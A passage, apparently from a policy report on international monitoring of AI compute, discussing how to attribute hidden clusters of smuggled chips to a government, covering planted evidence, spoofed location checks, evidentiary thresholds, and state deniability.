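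A high probability can also be unfair to the accused. If nine of the last ten hidden clusters in State C had belonged to the government, the odds that a new one did too would start at 9 to 1 before anyone had examined it. State C could not rebut those odds, because they come from past cases and not from evidence about this cluster. A finding of direction should therefore require at least one piece of evidence that ties a state body to these particular chips. The published report should explain what each piece of evidence shows and leave out the percentage, since readers would mistake it for a measurement.

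### Planted evidence

Several parties could gain from framing State C. The smugglers might claim a ministry as their client to get lighter sentences, State B might want to shift the blame, and a rival might want grounds for sanctions. Some kinds of evidence would be much harder for them to fake than others.

Faking the cluster itself would be very expensive. A rival would have to put $64 million worth of working chips in a building in State C and power them for months, and the electricity company, the landlord and the neighbours would all remember it. The evidence linking the cluster to the government supports the most serious accusation, but it is also the cheapest and easiest to fake. A rival might need only a forged purchase order, a few user accounts in an institute's name, a small payment through a bank account that resembles a ministry's, or one witness with a rehearsed story.

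Technical evidence can also be faked. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who controls the trusted servers used in signal-delay checks could falsify the measurements directly. Someone with a missing chip's secret key could also make it appear to be in State C when it was elsewhere. A location check should therefore lead to an inspection, where inspectors switch on the chips and compare each one's cryptographic identity with the maker's records.

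Before finding that a government directed the smuggling or used the chips, a monitoring body should require two pieces of evidence from sources that no single party could have tampered with both of. The institute's computers and the receiving bank's records would qualify if investigators copied both themselves. A document from State A's intelligence service and a witness introduced by the same service would not. Letting State C reply before publication would help here too, because it may be able to show that the officer who supposedly signed an order had retired the year before.

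### Governments that keep their distance

A government that expects an investigation will avoid leaving such records. Instead of giving orders, it can rely on guaranteed prices and lenient customs officers, and these may not amount to the control that attribution requires.

A government can distance itself from the purchase of smuggled chips more easily than from their use. If the army wants to train models on the chips, somebody has to give its engineers access, transfer its data and collect the results. Investigators who can't reconstruct the purchase should therefore concentrate on who uses the chips, including anyone who rents them through shell companies. If a thorough search found no military users, that would be real evidence that the cluster was private.

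Notice also weakens deniability, because the ministry then has to close the site, explain why it has not, or accept a finding that it tolerated the site. If a second cluster appears with the same financier and the same lenient customs post, the body can cite the first notice and ask what the ministry changed.

Some governments will still avoid the most serious finding, that they directed the smuggling. A state that wants its private companies to have more computing power may never need to handle a chip itself. If its officials know about the smuggling and do nothing, the monitoring body should find that the state knowingly tolerated it, not that it directed it merely because it got what it wanted. Other parties could still stop selling the state chips, demand that it shut the cluster down, and take countermeasures proportionate to that breach.
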